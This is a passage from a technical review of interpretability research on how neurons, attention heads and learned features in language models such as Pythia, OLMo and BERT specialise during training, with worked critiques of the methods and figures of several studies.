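Necessity is 100% if averaging $C$ removes the preference for the right verb. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping $C$ alone changes the prediction as much as changing the subject. For example, if averaging lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, necessity is 78%. If swapping changes the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, sufficiency is 83%.

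"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use because the rest of the model keeps running normally. A high sufficiency score shows that $C$ can change the verb form, but not that $C$ could produce agreement with everything else switched off. A low necessity score can also be misleading because, as with single-neuron ablations, another component may carry the same information.

To find the relevant neurons, Yao and colleagues scored every neuron at the subject's position by its activation times the gradient of the agreement gap, computed on a linearised version of the model. This method, called relevance patching, estimates each neuron's contribution without a separate experiment for each one. They then intervened on the top $k$ neurons together, $C_k$, and looked for the smallest set that passes 50% on both scores:

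$$k_{50}=\min\left\{k:\min\left(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k),\mathrm{Suff}(C_k)\right)\ge 50\%\right\}$$

The experiments tested only neuron counts that were powers of two, and $k_{50}$ was interpolated between them. If 16 neurons reached 40% and 32 reached 60%, $k_{50}$ would be about 23, even though no count between 16 and 32 was tested. Small differences in $k_{50}$ therefore mean little. A better ranking of the neurons might also find a smaller set with the same effect.

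### The same behaviour from fewer neurons

Yao and colleagues studied pythia-1b and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, nine of them from PolyPythias. They found the neurons and heads using 400 minimal pairs, such as "the guard near the doctors" and "the guards near the doctors", and tested them on 192 other pairs.

Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because the models gave the singular verb a higher probability whatever the subject, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and pythia-1b had an accuracy of 99.0%. These figures fell to 91.7% and 94.8% respectively by the end of training, while the agreement gap stayed about the same or grew a little.

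The mechanism behind this behaviour changed much more. For pythia-1b:

| Step | $k_{50}$ at the subject | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The percentages for heads are the lower of necessity and sufficiency.

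In the eight smaller runs without serious training problems, $k_{50}$ fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. Most of the fall usually came before step 18,000. In two runs, $k_{50}$ later about doubled from its lowest value, and pythia-1b also ended above its minimum. The circuit therefore shrank early and then levelled off or grew a little.

The agreement gap was stable, so the fall in $k_{50}$ does not come from a change in how strongly the models preferred the right verb. However, the first $k_{50}$ values could still be too high if the ranking of neurons was less accurate early in training. Yao and colleagues tried a second version of the ranking that also counts a neuron's effects through later feed-forward layers. They again found control over agreement concentrated in far fewer neurons at the end of training. Both versions rely on gradients, so they could share some errors.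 Adding neurons one at a time according to their measured effect would be slower but would check for these errors.

Most of the neurons in the smaller, later sets were also in the larger, earlier ones. In pythia-1b, 70 of the 83 neurons at step 5,000 were among the 555 at step 2,000, and 29 of the final 31 were in the set at step 50,000. The model has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, so random sets of these sizes would share less than one neuron on average. In the smaller runs, a median of 85% of the neurons in each run's smallest set appeared in every set from step 8,000 onwards.

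This is far less turnover than the drifting ranks of OLMoE's domain neurons might suggest, but those rankings covered every neuron in a layer, while $k_{50}$ concerns only the top few dozen. The early surplus is more like the short-lived burst of German neurons that Quirke and colleagues found.

Training loss jumped suddenly in two of the ten smaller runs, seeds 3 and 4, which are the outliers among the PolyPythias runs. Their $k_{50}$ rose again at the same points, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 3 kept making verbs agree throughout, and its $k_{50}$ fell back to 30, but those 30 neurons included none of the 12 in its set at step 50,000. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. It finished with a $k_{50}$ of 255, and its final set included only one of the 35 neurons from step 50,000. Yao and colleagues think that training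 ended before seed 4's circuit could shrink again.

These two runs also serve as an unplanned control. Their $k_{50}$ sets turn over almost completely, so the method does not automatically produce the high overlap seen in the other runs.

### Different heads for the same job

The neurons at the subject can affect the verb only if attention carries their signal to the position where the model predicts the verb. In pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this signal at step 2,000, but a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

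No model had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This is weaker evidence of reorganisation than the change in which head ranked first. The third head in pythia-1b scored only 7% at step 2,000, so another head could take third place without making much difference.

Yao and colleagues also measured which head passed on each neuron's signal. They swapped a neuron's activation at a position before the prediction position, then repeated the swap while holding the head's value from that earlier position fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared had gone through that head. As layer 13's head became dominant, the effects of the agreement neurons increasingly went through it instead of through layer 15.

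This could have happened without any change in the neurons themselves, although the paper describes it as neurons changing allegiance. A neuron adds its output to a vector that all later layers can read, so a new attention head could have started reading the same signal. Comparing each neuron's output weights before and after the shift would help show whether the neurons had adapted too.

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), traced agreement and other tasks through Pythia's 154 checkpoints, treating each feed-forward block as one unit. It found that the steps of the computation stayed stable, though the components carrying them out could change. The neuron-level results show that some components change faster than others. After step 8,000, mostly the same neurons remained important at the subject, even in runs where the leading attention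 head changed.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit by hand for the fully trained pythia-1b. They started with 21 neurons, chosen mainly by relevance patching, and dropped three that made little difference. The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, the head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb.

The ten subject neurons detect plural nouns. In a test of 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, their average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 for plurals and about −0.1 for singulars. Their activations were also close to zero for verbs, adjectives and other words. The model therefore seems to represent a singular subject partly by the absence of a plural signal, which is consistent with it choosing singular verbs every time early in training.

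The head then carries this signal forward. Its output is 256 numbers, but a single direction in that output accounts for practically all of the head's influence on agreement. Averaging the output along that direction alone had about the same effect as averaging the whole output, while averaging everything else slightly increased the preference for the right verb.

Three of the eight neurons at the prediction position push towards the correct verb. One, for example, fires after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely. The other five push towards the wrong verb, and removing all five widens the agreement gap by 25%. The paper does not establish why the model has these five neurons, but they may keep it from becoming overconfident, as the confidence neurons described by Stolfo and colleagues do.

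Together, the 18 neurons and the head are 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Intervening on the head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and positions raises these scores only slightly, to 83% and 88%. These figures exclude the first feed-forward layer because averaging it damages the prediction much more generally. Yao and colleagues suspect that this layer determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and that their circuit then carries the information to the verb.

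The circuit also works on sentences unlike those used to find it. Its sufficiency was 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia, 82% with new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, but it fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "the guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons near the verb may depend on the previous word being a noun. Testing only the original template would have made them look like general agreement neurons.

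### An index of syntactic sensitivity

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, measured a wider range of grammar without intervening on the model at each checkpoint. They used BLiMP, which contains 67,000 English minimal pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "the author laughs loudly" and "the author laugh loudly". For each sentence, they averaged a layer's vectors over all tokens and scaled the result to unit length. They then subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's vector from the grammatical one's to get a difference vector, $\Delta h$.

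The Syntactic Sensitivity Index for a grammatical phenomenon $p$ is how similar these differences are within the phenomenon, minus how similar they are to those from other phenomena:

$$\mathrm{SSI}_p=\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{i,j\in p\\ i\ne j}}\cos(\Delta h_i,\Delta h_j)-\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{i\in p\\ j\notin p}}\cos(\Delta h_i,\Delta h_j)$$

Like the overlap gap, it compares agreement within a category with agreement across categories. A layer scores high if, for example, all errors in subject–verb agreement shift its vectors in one direction and errors in ellipsis shift them in another.

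Duan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and computed the index at checkpoints from zero to about 2 billion tokens. It stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens, then rose gradually, by an average of 0.02 between the untrained model and the last checkpoint. The index rose earliest for ellipsis, mostly in the lower layers. For argument structure (which verbs can take which objects), it rose steeply in the middle layers. For agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book", it rose more slowly and peaked in the upper layers.

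The index also rose with accuracy on BLiMP, both in GPT-2 and in a small Pythia model. But the comparison used the distance of the index and of accuracy from their own final values. Any two quantities that settle during training will tend to correlate on such a measure, even if neither affects the other. The Pythia checkpoints also stop at about step 1,000, before the larger models in Yao and colleagues' study had mastered agreement. Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints through to the end of training would be more informative.

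Even a perfect correlation would not make the index a substitute for intervention, because the index misses some of the neurons that matter most. For example, "the author laughs" and "the author laugh" are identical up to the verb, so a model that reads from left to right has the same activations on "author" in both. Neurons that detect plurals at the subject would therefore contribute nothing to the difference.

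Signals at the verb can cancel out too. Suppose a layer records only whether the verb ends in "s". The difference points in one direction for "the author laughs / laugh" and in the opposite direction for "the authors laugh / laughs". With equal numbers of each, the average similarity is about zero. The index rises only if the layer also represents something common to both errors.

Duan and colleagues ran an ablation on finished models. They call the units they ablated neurons, although the total of 9,216 in GPT-2 matches the number of hidden dimensions. Zeroing the 5% most sensitive to syntax raised GPT-2's perplexity on grammatical sentences by an average of 631 points, while zeroing random units had a negligible effect. An increase that large suggests that the model had largely stopped working as a language model. Checking whether it still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical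 ones would have tested its grasp of grammar more directly.

The index varies across layers in a similar way in GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Their layer profiles had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia. However, the most sensitive dimensions in two GPT-2 runs overlapped by only 1.49%. Duan and colleagues take this to mean that the runs implement similar abilities through different circuits. But hidden dimensions, like neurons, do not line up across seeds, so a low overlap is expected even if the circuits are similar. Two random sets of 467 dimensions out of 9,216 would overlap by about 5%, or 2.6% as a Jaccard index.

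The paper also describes a "critical period" in which the seeds differ early and then converge after about 16 million tokens, but its statistics suggest the opposite. The normalised difference between two seeds averaged −0.02 up to 16 million tokens and 0.19 afterwards, which the appendix describes as greater divergence later in training. The early figure is hard to interpret because an absolute difference cannot be negative. The minus sign presumably comes from dividing by an average index that was close to zero and sometimes below it.

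### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied factual recall by tracking attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in OLMo-7B. It used 40 checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 200,000, plus the final model at about step 650,000. The 160 facts included capitals, official languages, company headquarters and film directors. For each predicted token, the analysis worked backwards from the output and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

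They then gave each component a role based on how often it appeared in these traces. On average, a general component contributes to more than 10% of all token positions in the test sentences. An entity component exceeds 10% only for names and answers, a relation component only for the answers to one kind of question, and a fact component only for the answer to a particular fact.

The number of active heads grew from 113 out of 1,024 at the first checkpoint to 423 in the final model. General heads rose from 94 to 233, relation heads from 8 to 78 and fact heads from 11 to 99. General heads mostly kept their role. Fact heads changed the most, and the set of fact heads at step 200,000 had a Jaccard index of about 0.2 with the final set. That comparison spans more than two thirds of training, so it provides little information about how quickly the heads changed.

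Some of this turnover comes from how the roles are defined. In a relation with 14 facts and one-token answers, a head that contributes to one answer takes part in 7% of them, so it is a fact head. If it also contributes to a second answer, it takes part in 14% and becomes a relation head. A head's role can therefore change because one contribution moved slightly above or below the threshold. Recording how much each head contributes to each fact, and correlating those values between checkpoints, would avoid this problem.

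Feed-forward layers changed much less. Most were general early on, and many became relation components when the model's accuracy passed 80%. They rarely kept a specialised role for long. But the study compared 1,024 heads with 32 feed-forward layers, and used a threshold of 10% for the heads but 90% for the layers. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, so its role could stay the same while many of its neurons changed theirs. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that grouping so many neurons together may make feed-forward layers look general.

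Yao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion and are more convincing, because the study followed individual neurons and tested them by intervention. For agreement, at least, in runs where the leading head changed, the important neurons usually stayed important for longer than that head did. The contributions in OLMo-7B come from tracing alone, so they do not show how much the model's performance would drop without a given component.

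The study also found that OLMo-7B learned facts about places earlier than facts about people. It first reached 80% accuracy on the location group at step 25,000 and on names of authors, directors and chief executives at step 70,000. The people, books and companies in the second group appeared about 2,000 times each on average in a large text collection, compared with 92,000 times for those in the first group. Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts that the final model knew well, so some rise in accuracy was inevitable, but that selection does not explain why accuracy rose earlier for one group.

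### Suppressing a specialised pattern during training

A head can follow grammar closely without having much influence on the output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "the flower by the bed is", they forced all four to attend only to "bed". They then scored how strongly the model preferred continuations that suit the subject, such as "blooming". A score of 1 means the preference matches that for a sentence with only the flower, and 0 means it matches that for a sentence with only the bed. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. On this measure, the drop was not significantly larger than for four random heads.

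Yao and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the verb, which helps explain why those heads mattered so much more. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of GPT-2 may carry the same information, or that the four heads were important only earlier in training. They could not test the second explanation because OpenAI did not release GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints. Stanford's repeat runs of the same architecture would allow this test once researchers had found the corresponding heads in each run.

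Checkpoints could show when a head matters, but not whether the model needed it to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) investigated that question in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by changing the training of BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In ordinary training, some of BERT's heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, around step 20,000. This was near the start of a steep drop in the loss, and accuracy on BLiMP rose soon afterwards.

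To control this pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ adds up the strongest attention in each direction between the two words, across all heads. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

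| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Language-task score (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the attention pattern suppressed from the start of training, BERT had 100,000 steps to find another solution, but it still ended up worse at grammar. Observing checkpoints had shown only that the pattern came before the improvement in grammar, and some third change in the model could have caused both. Removing heads from the finished BERT would not settle the matter either, because a model may come to depend on a component it could have learned to do without. The rise in BLiMP accuracy also followed the attention pattern when Chen and colleagues shifted the pattern's timing, which makes a coincidence less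 likely.

On BLiMP, where guessing gives 0.50, ordinary BERT scored 0.74 and the model with the syntactic attention pattern suppressed scored 0.67, about 70% as far above chance. Some grammatical knowledge clearly developed by other means, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong for BLiMP as a whole. Strengthening the pattern did not improve grammar either, and across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not reliably better on BLiMP.

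Briefly suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, which suggests that early syntactic attention competes with other useful ways of predicting words. Checkpoints of an ordinary run could not have shown this. The advantage faded with longer training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the attention pattern and, when long enough, prevented its sudden rise even after the penalty ended. The worst results came from lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the suppressed model's own rapid improvement.

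The penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together and related in meaning, so penalising attention between them could make many predictions harder. The suppressed model's higher loss is consistent with this. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words at the same distances. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the damage would not be specific to syntactic attention.

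The amount of text usually grows with the number of training steps, and it may matter too. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two in *Attention Head Specialization* by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and taking each model's best checkpoint. Syntactic heads appeared only above a certain range of dataset sizes. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, the researchers also found that heads can come to differ just by fitting noise in a small dataset. Different attention patterns therefore don't prove useful specialisation, even if they develop during training.

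Leavitt and Morcos, cited by Chen and colleagues, applied the same kind of intervention to neurons. They controlled neurons' selectivity during training and found that selectivity often did harm. A follow-up found that networks needed selective neurons only early in training. A similar penalty on plural-selective neurons in a small Pythia model would show whether agreement can develop without them.

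## Following learned features instead of neurons

Yao and colleagues traced verb agreement in Pythia to a few dozen neurons. But a single neuron may be the wrong unit to follow if the model stores features as overlapping patterns across neurons (superposition). Each feature is then a direction in a layer's activations, and a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several features, can appear to specialise just because one feature's direction has shifted towards that neuron's axis.

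Suppose two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, have activations of (0.8, 0.6) on French text and (−0.6, 0.8) on chemistry text early in training. Later, their activations are (1, 0) on French and (0, 1) on chemistry. The second neuron used to respond to both and now responds only to chemistry, so a study of single neurons would report a new chemistry neuron. But the two activation patterns have only rotated to align with individual neurons. Their lengths and the right angle between them are unchanged, and a classifier that uses both neurons' activations can separate French from chemistry equally well at both checkpoints.

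### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of feature directions. The set of features is its dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints number their features in unrelated orders, so the features have to be matched. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this matching is error-prone, because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

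A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Run the same text through each checkpoint $c$, and let $x_c$ be the resulting vector at a chosen layer. The version in *Crosscoding Through Time* computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}x_c+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and training minimises

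$$\sum_c\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

where $d_i^c$, a column of $W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second makes it costly to use many features.

All checkpoints share the strengths $f_i$, but each has its own directions, so a feature can rotate during training and keep the same index $i$. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, the penalty pushes the length of its direction at that checkpoint towards zero. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether this length is a fair measure of a feature's presence. They trained linear classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint, and the classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length.

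Sharing the strengths means that a feature's meaning cannot broaden. If a detector for Spanish "casa" gradually starts responding to English "house" as well, the crosscoder needs another feature to describe the new behaviour, so the change looks like a new feature appearing. Crosscoders are therefore poorly suited to finding out whether individual language detectors merge.

Ge and colleagues applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and mostly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles to each other, and the directions kept turning slowly afterwards.

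The sharp turn is weak evidence that features change direction, because these features hardly existed before step 1,000 and the direction of a near-zero vector is mostly noise. The slow turning is better evidence. However, the crosscoders were trained on the vector that passes between layers, so the result does not show features aligning with neurons. Showing that would require a crosscoder trained on the activations inside a feed-forward layer.

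### From word endings to classes of noun

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without helping with a given task. *Crosscoding Through Time* therefore measures each feature's indirect effect, which is how far setting it to zero shifts the model towards the wrong answer:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i^c=m_{\text{without } i}-m_{\text{intact}},\qquad m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct})$$

The relative indirect effect is checkpoint $c$'s share of the total:

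$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares don't measure how large the effects are, and they leave out the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another counts as shared. They also depend on the model's overall confidence. Suppose a feature always supplies a tenth of the preference for the right verb, and that preference grows from 1 to 4. The feature's effects are 0.1 and 0.4, so its share at the later checkpoint is 0.8, although its role has not changed.

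The study covers Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. The researchers chose checkpoints where accuracy on verb agreement or the activations of the middle layer changed markedly. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and accuracy rose from about 50% at the first to over 90% at the third. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and compared two or three checkpoints at the middle layer. The researchers labelled the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, using the text that activated them most and without seeing the relative effects.

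In the comparison of 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for the irregular plurals "people" and "men". These are some of the features from the three later Pythia checkpoints:

| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
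| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The paper concludes that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting abstract grammatical classes, but some of the listed features don't fit this trend. The features specific to the last checkpoint include two that detect line breaks and one that detects first names, while a detector for regular plurals belongs almost entirely to the 4-billion-token checkpoint. The trend is plausible, but it rests on a few dozen hand-labelled features. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and those that peaked later tended to be more complex. The correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

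In BLOOM, some early features, such as a detector for English main verbs, worked in only one language. By the last checkpoint, the ten most important features for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially between those written in Latin script. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets, so not all of this overlap reflects shared grammar.

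To check the scores, the researchers removed the top features one at a time and measured the damage at each checkpoint. The ratio of the damage at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation with the relative indirect effect of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. A similar score based on the lengths of the feature directions had correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. The researchers had estimated the indirect effects from gradients to avoid removing every feature separately. With perfect estimates, the correlation would be exactly 1, because both quantities would rank the features by the same ratio. The test therefore shows that the estimates are good, but not that the labels are right or that the dictionary is complete.

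The crosscoder's dictionary of features seems incomplete. Replacing the middle layer's vectors with the crosscoder's version raised Pythia's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion, where the increase corresponds to multiplying perplexity by 1.7. The crosscoder's version is therefore least complete at the checkpoint where the paper reports the most abstract features, and some features that seem to have vanished by then may only be missing from the dictionary.

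Yao and colleagues studied the same Pythia model and found that most of the neurons important for agreement at the end of training were already important much earlier. The crosscoder analysis, by contrast, showed new features arising long after accuracy had levelled off. These results can both be true if the same neurons gradually changed what they respond to, since a refined detector would appear in a crosscoder as a new feature. Yao and colleagues also examined neurons at the subject, whereas the crosscoder covered every position.

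### Building the dictionary into the model

In the 24-layer version of the transformer in *TopK Language Models*, the first 22 layers keep only the 64 largest of their 1,024 or 2,048 values for each token. The hidden dimensions themselves then serve as features, so the model needs no separate dictionary. Dimension 894, for example, is the same unit at every checkpoint. It is also the same unit in every layer, because each layer adds its output to a common vector.

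In the finished model, the average token entropy of a dimension in the sparse layers was between 6 and 7 nats, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary model. A dimension that responds equally to about 670 tokens has an entropy of 6.5 nats, and one that responds equally to about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary has an entropy of 9.4. Semantic entropy was 3.0 to 3.7, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 in the ordinary model.

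Part of the fall in entropy during training may come from how the researchers introduced sparsity. They phased it in over the first 4,000 of 20,000 steps, and setting small activations to zero can concentrate a dimension on fewer tokens even if the model learns nothing. Any fall after step 4,000 is better evidence of specialisation. Applying the same cut-off to a network with random weights would show how much of the fall happens without learning.

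The paper's main example is dimension 894, which responds to the word "work". It responded only in the lower layers during the first 1,000 steps, but later in nearly all layers. The layers' responses are not independent, because once a lower layer writes a strong signal into the dimension, the common vector carries it to higher layers, where it remains as long as it is among the 64 largest values.

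The researchers also raised the dimension's activation while the model continued a story. The model wrote about a power plant and an engine in increasingly broken sentences, so the intervention clearly changed the output, though the link to "work" is loose. This one example shows that a dimension can be followed through layers and checkpoints, but not how many dimensions develop this way or when they typically do, especially since the researchers picked dimension 894 because it ended up with a clear meaning.

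The sparsity also hurts performance. In the larger 24-layer model, it raised perplexity from 9.3 to 11.6 and cut accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. That drop is large, although the paper describes the two kinds of model as broadly comparable. Because the sparse model is so much weaker, specialisation in it may not develop as it does in an ordinary model.

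### How heads respond to patterns of text

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes each token by how its prediction depends on the weights of each attention head, without using neurons or a dictionary. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward layers.

Keep all the weights fixed except those of one head, $C$, and nudge these at random many times, favouring nudges that keep the overall loss $L$ low. Each nudge also changes $\ell_{xy}$, the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. With $L^*$ for the loss before any nudge, the head's susceptibility for that token is

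$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(L-L^*,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

Suppose that one nudge raises the overall loss by 0.01 and the loss on the token by 0.03, and another raises them by 0.03 and 0.09. The loss on the token rises by 0.02 more than the overall loss in the first case and by 0.06 more in the second. This gap grows with the overall loss, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the prediction worse.

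Wang and colleagues computed the 16 susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens and drew maps that place tokens with similar values close together. They coloured the tokens by pattern, such as word endings, numbers, and induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats an earlier pair. At step 900, the patterns were mostly mixed. Induction patterns separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the heads that predict them were forming. Spaces that follow a run of spaces also formed a group, which the researchers had not been looking for. They think the model counts spaces, but they do not know how.

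Most of the variation is shared across heads, so it doesn't reflect specialisation. A single direction, along which all the heads support or oppose a token together, accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. The remainder, which comes from differences between heads, grew about fourfold, from 1.2% to 4.8%.

The researchers repeated the training with three more seeds. The maps had a similar overall layout in all four runs, although different heads filled the same roles. Heads, like neurons, do not correspond one to one across seeds, but a difference in how many of them predict repetitions is informative. Two runs had two such heads, and the other two had one. The group of spaces also separated from the main body of tokens during training in only two of the runs. The researchers compared the layouts mostly by eye, and these maps can distort distances, so a numerical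 measure of agreement would make the similarity more convincing.

Larger models seem to group tokens in related ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities from the 14-million-parameter Pythia model to group tokens into clusters, and tokens in the same cluster also tended to be close together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Susceptibilities can reveal patterns that no one thought to label, but each one describes a whole component, so it cannot show which neurons or features within that component changed.

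### The case for neurons

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, a feature depends on how the dictionary was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the autoencoder's random seed. Only 42% of features recurred across seeds for a feed-forward layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints could therefore share only 42% of their features even if the model had not changed.

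A crosscoder removes the need to match features between checkpoints, but training it with a different seed could still produce a different set of features. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that crosscoders trained with three seeds rebuild activations about equally well, but this doesn't show whether they contain the same features. The paper does use a type of sparsity penalty that Paulo and Belrose found more stable than keeping a fixed number of features.

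The features that fail to recur may matter less than their number suggests. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Features that almost never recurred had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. They also tended to detect surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the features that nearly always recurred.

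This matters for the reported shift from word endings to grammar, because detectors for word endings are the kind of feature most likely to depend on the seed. However, *Crosscoding Through Time* selected features for their large effects, and unstable features usually have small ones. Retraining the crosscoder with a different seed would show whether the "-ans" detector reappears.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a circuit of about 200 neurons is enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, roughly as few as the number of autoencoder features needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that keeps the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside it is fixed at its average. Removing the circuit also had to destroy that preference. The result weakens one argument for dictionaries, that explanations in terms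 of neurons would be much more complicated.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by using relevance patching, the method Yao and colleagues used on Pythia, to choose the neurons.

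The result answers only part of the objection. A circuit can be small even if every neuron in it is polysemantic, because the test identifies which neurons matter for verbs without checking what else they do. The count also treats one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. Agreement is a simple task, so a concept that the model spreads over many neurons might still be easier to find with a dictionary. Still, the belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful no longer holds for agreement.

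### Which unit for which question

Neurons suit questions about the network's own parts, such as whether the same units keep their roles or what the model loses without them. Studying neurons also requires no extra training, whereas the resources needed to train a crosscoder grow with the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154. Features are better for asking when a model first represents something, because a feature can move from one set of neurons to another without disappearing. If a finding depends on a few particular features, researchers should train the dictionary more than once.

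Distinguishing a new feature from an existing one that has only become aligned with a neuron requires both kinds of measurement. For the chemistry neuron from the start of this section, one can record the neuron's selectivity at each checkpoint and also train a classifier on all the activations in its layer, testing both on fresh text. If the classifier was already accurate while the neuron was still unselective, and barely improves as the neuron's selectivity rises, the information was already in the layer and has become concentrated in one neuron. If both rise together, the layer has probably learned something new about chemistry.

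## Repeating the training run with other random seeds

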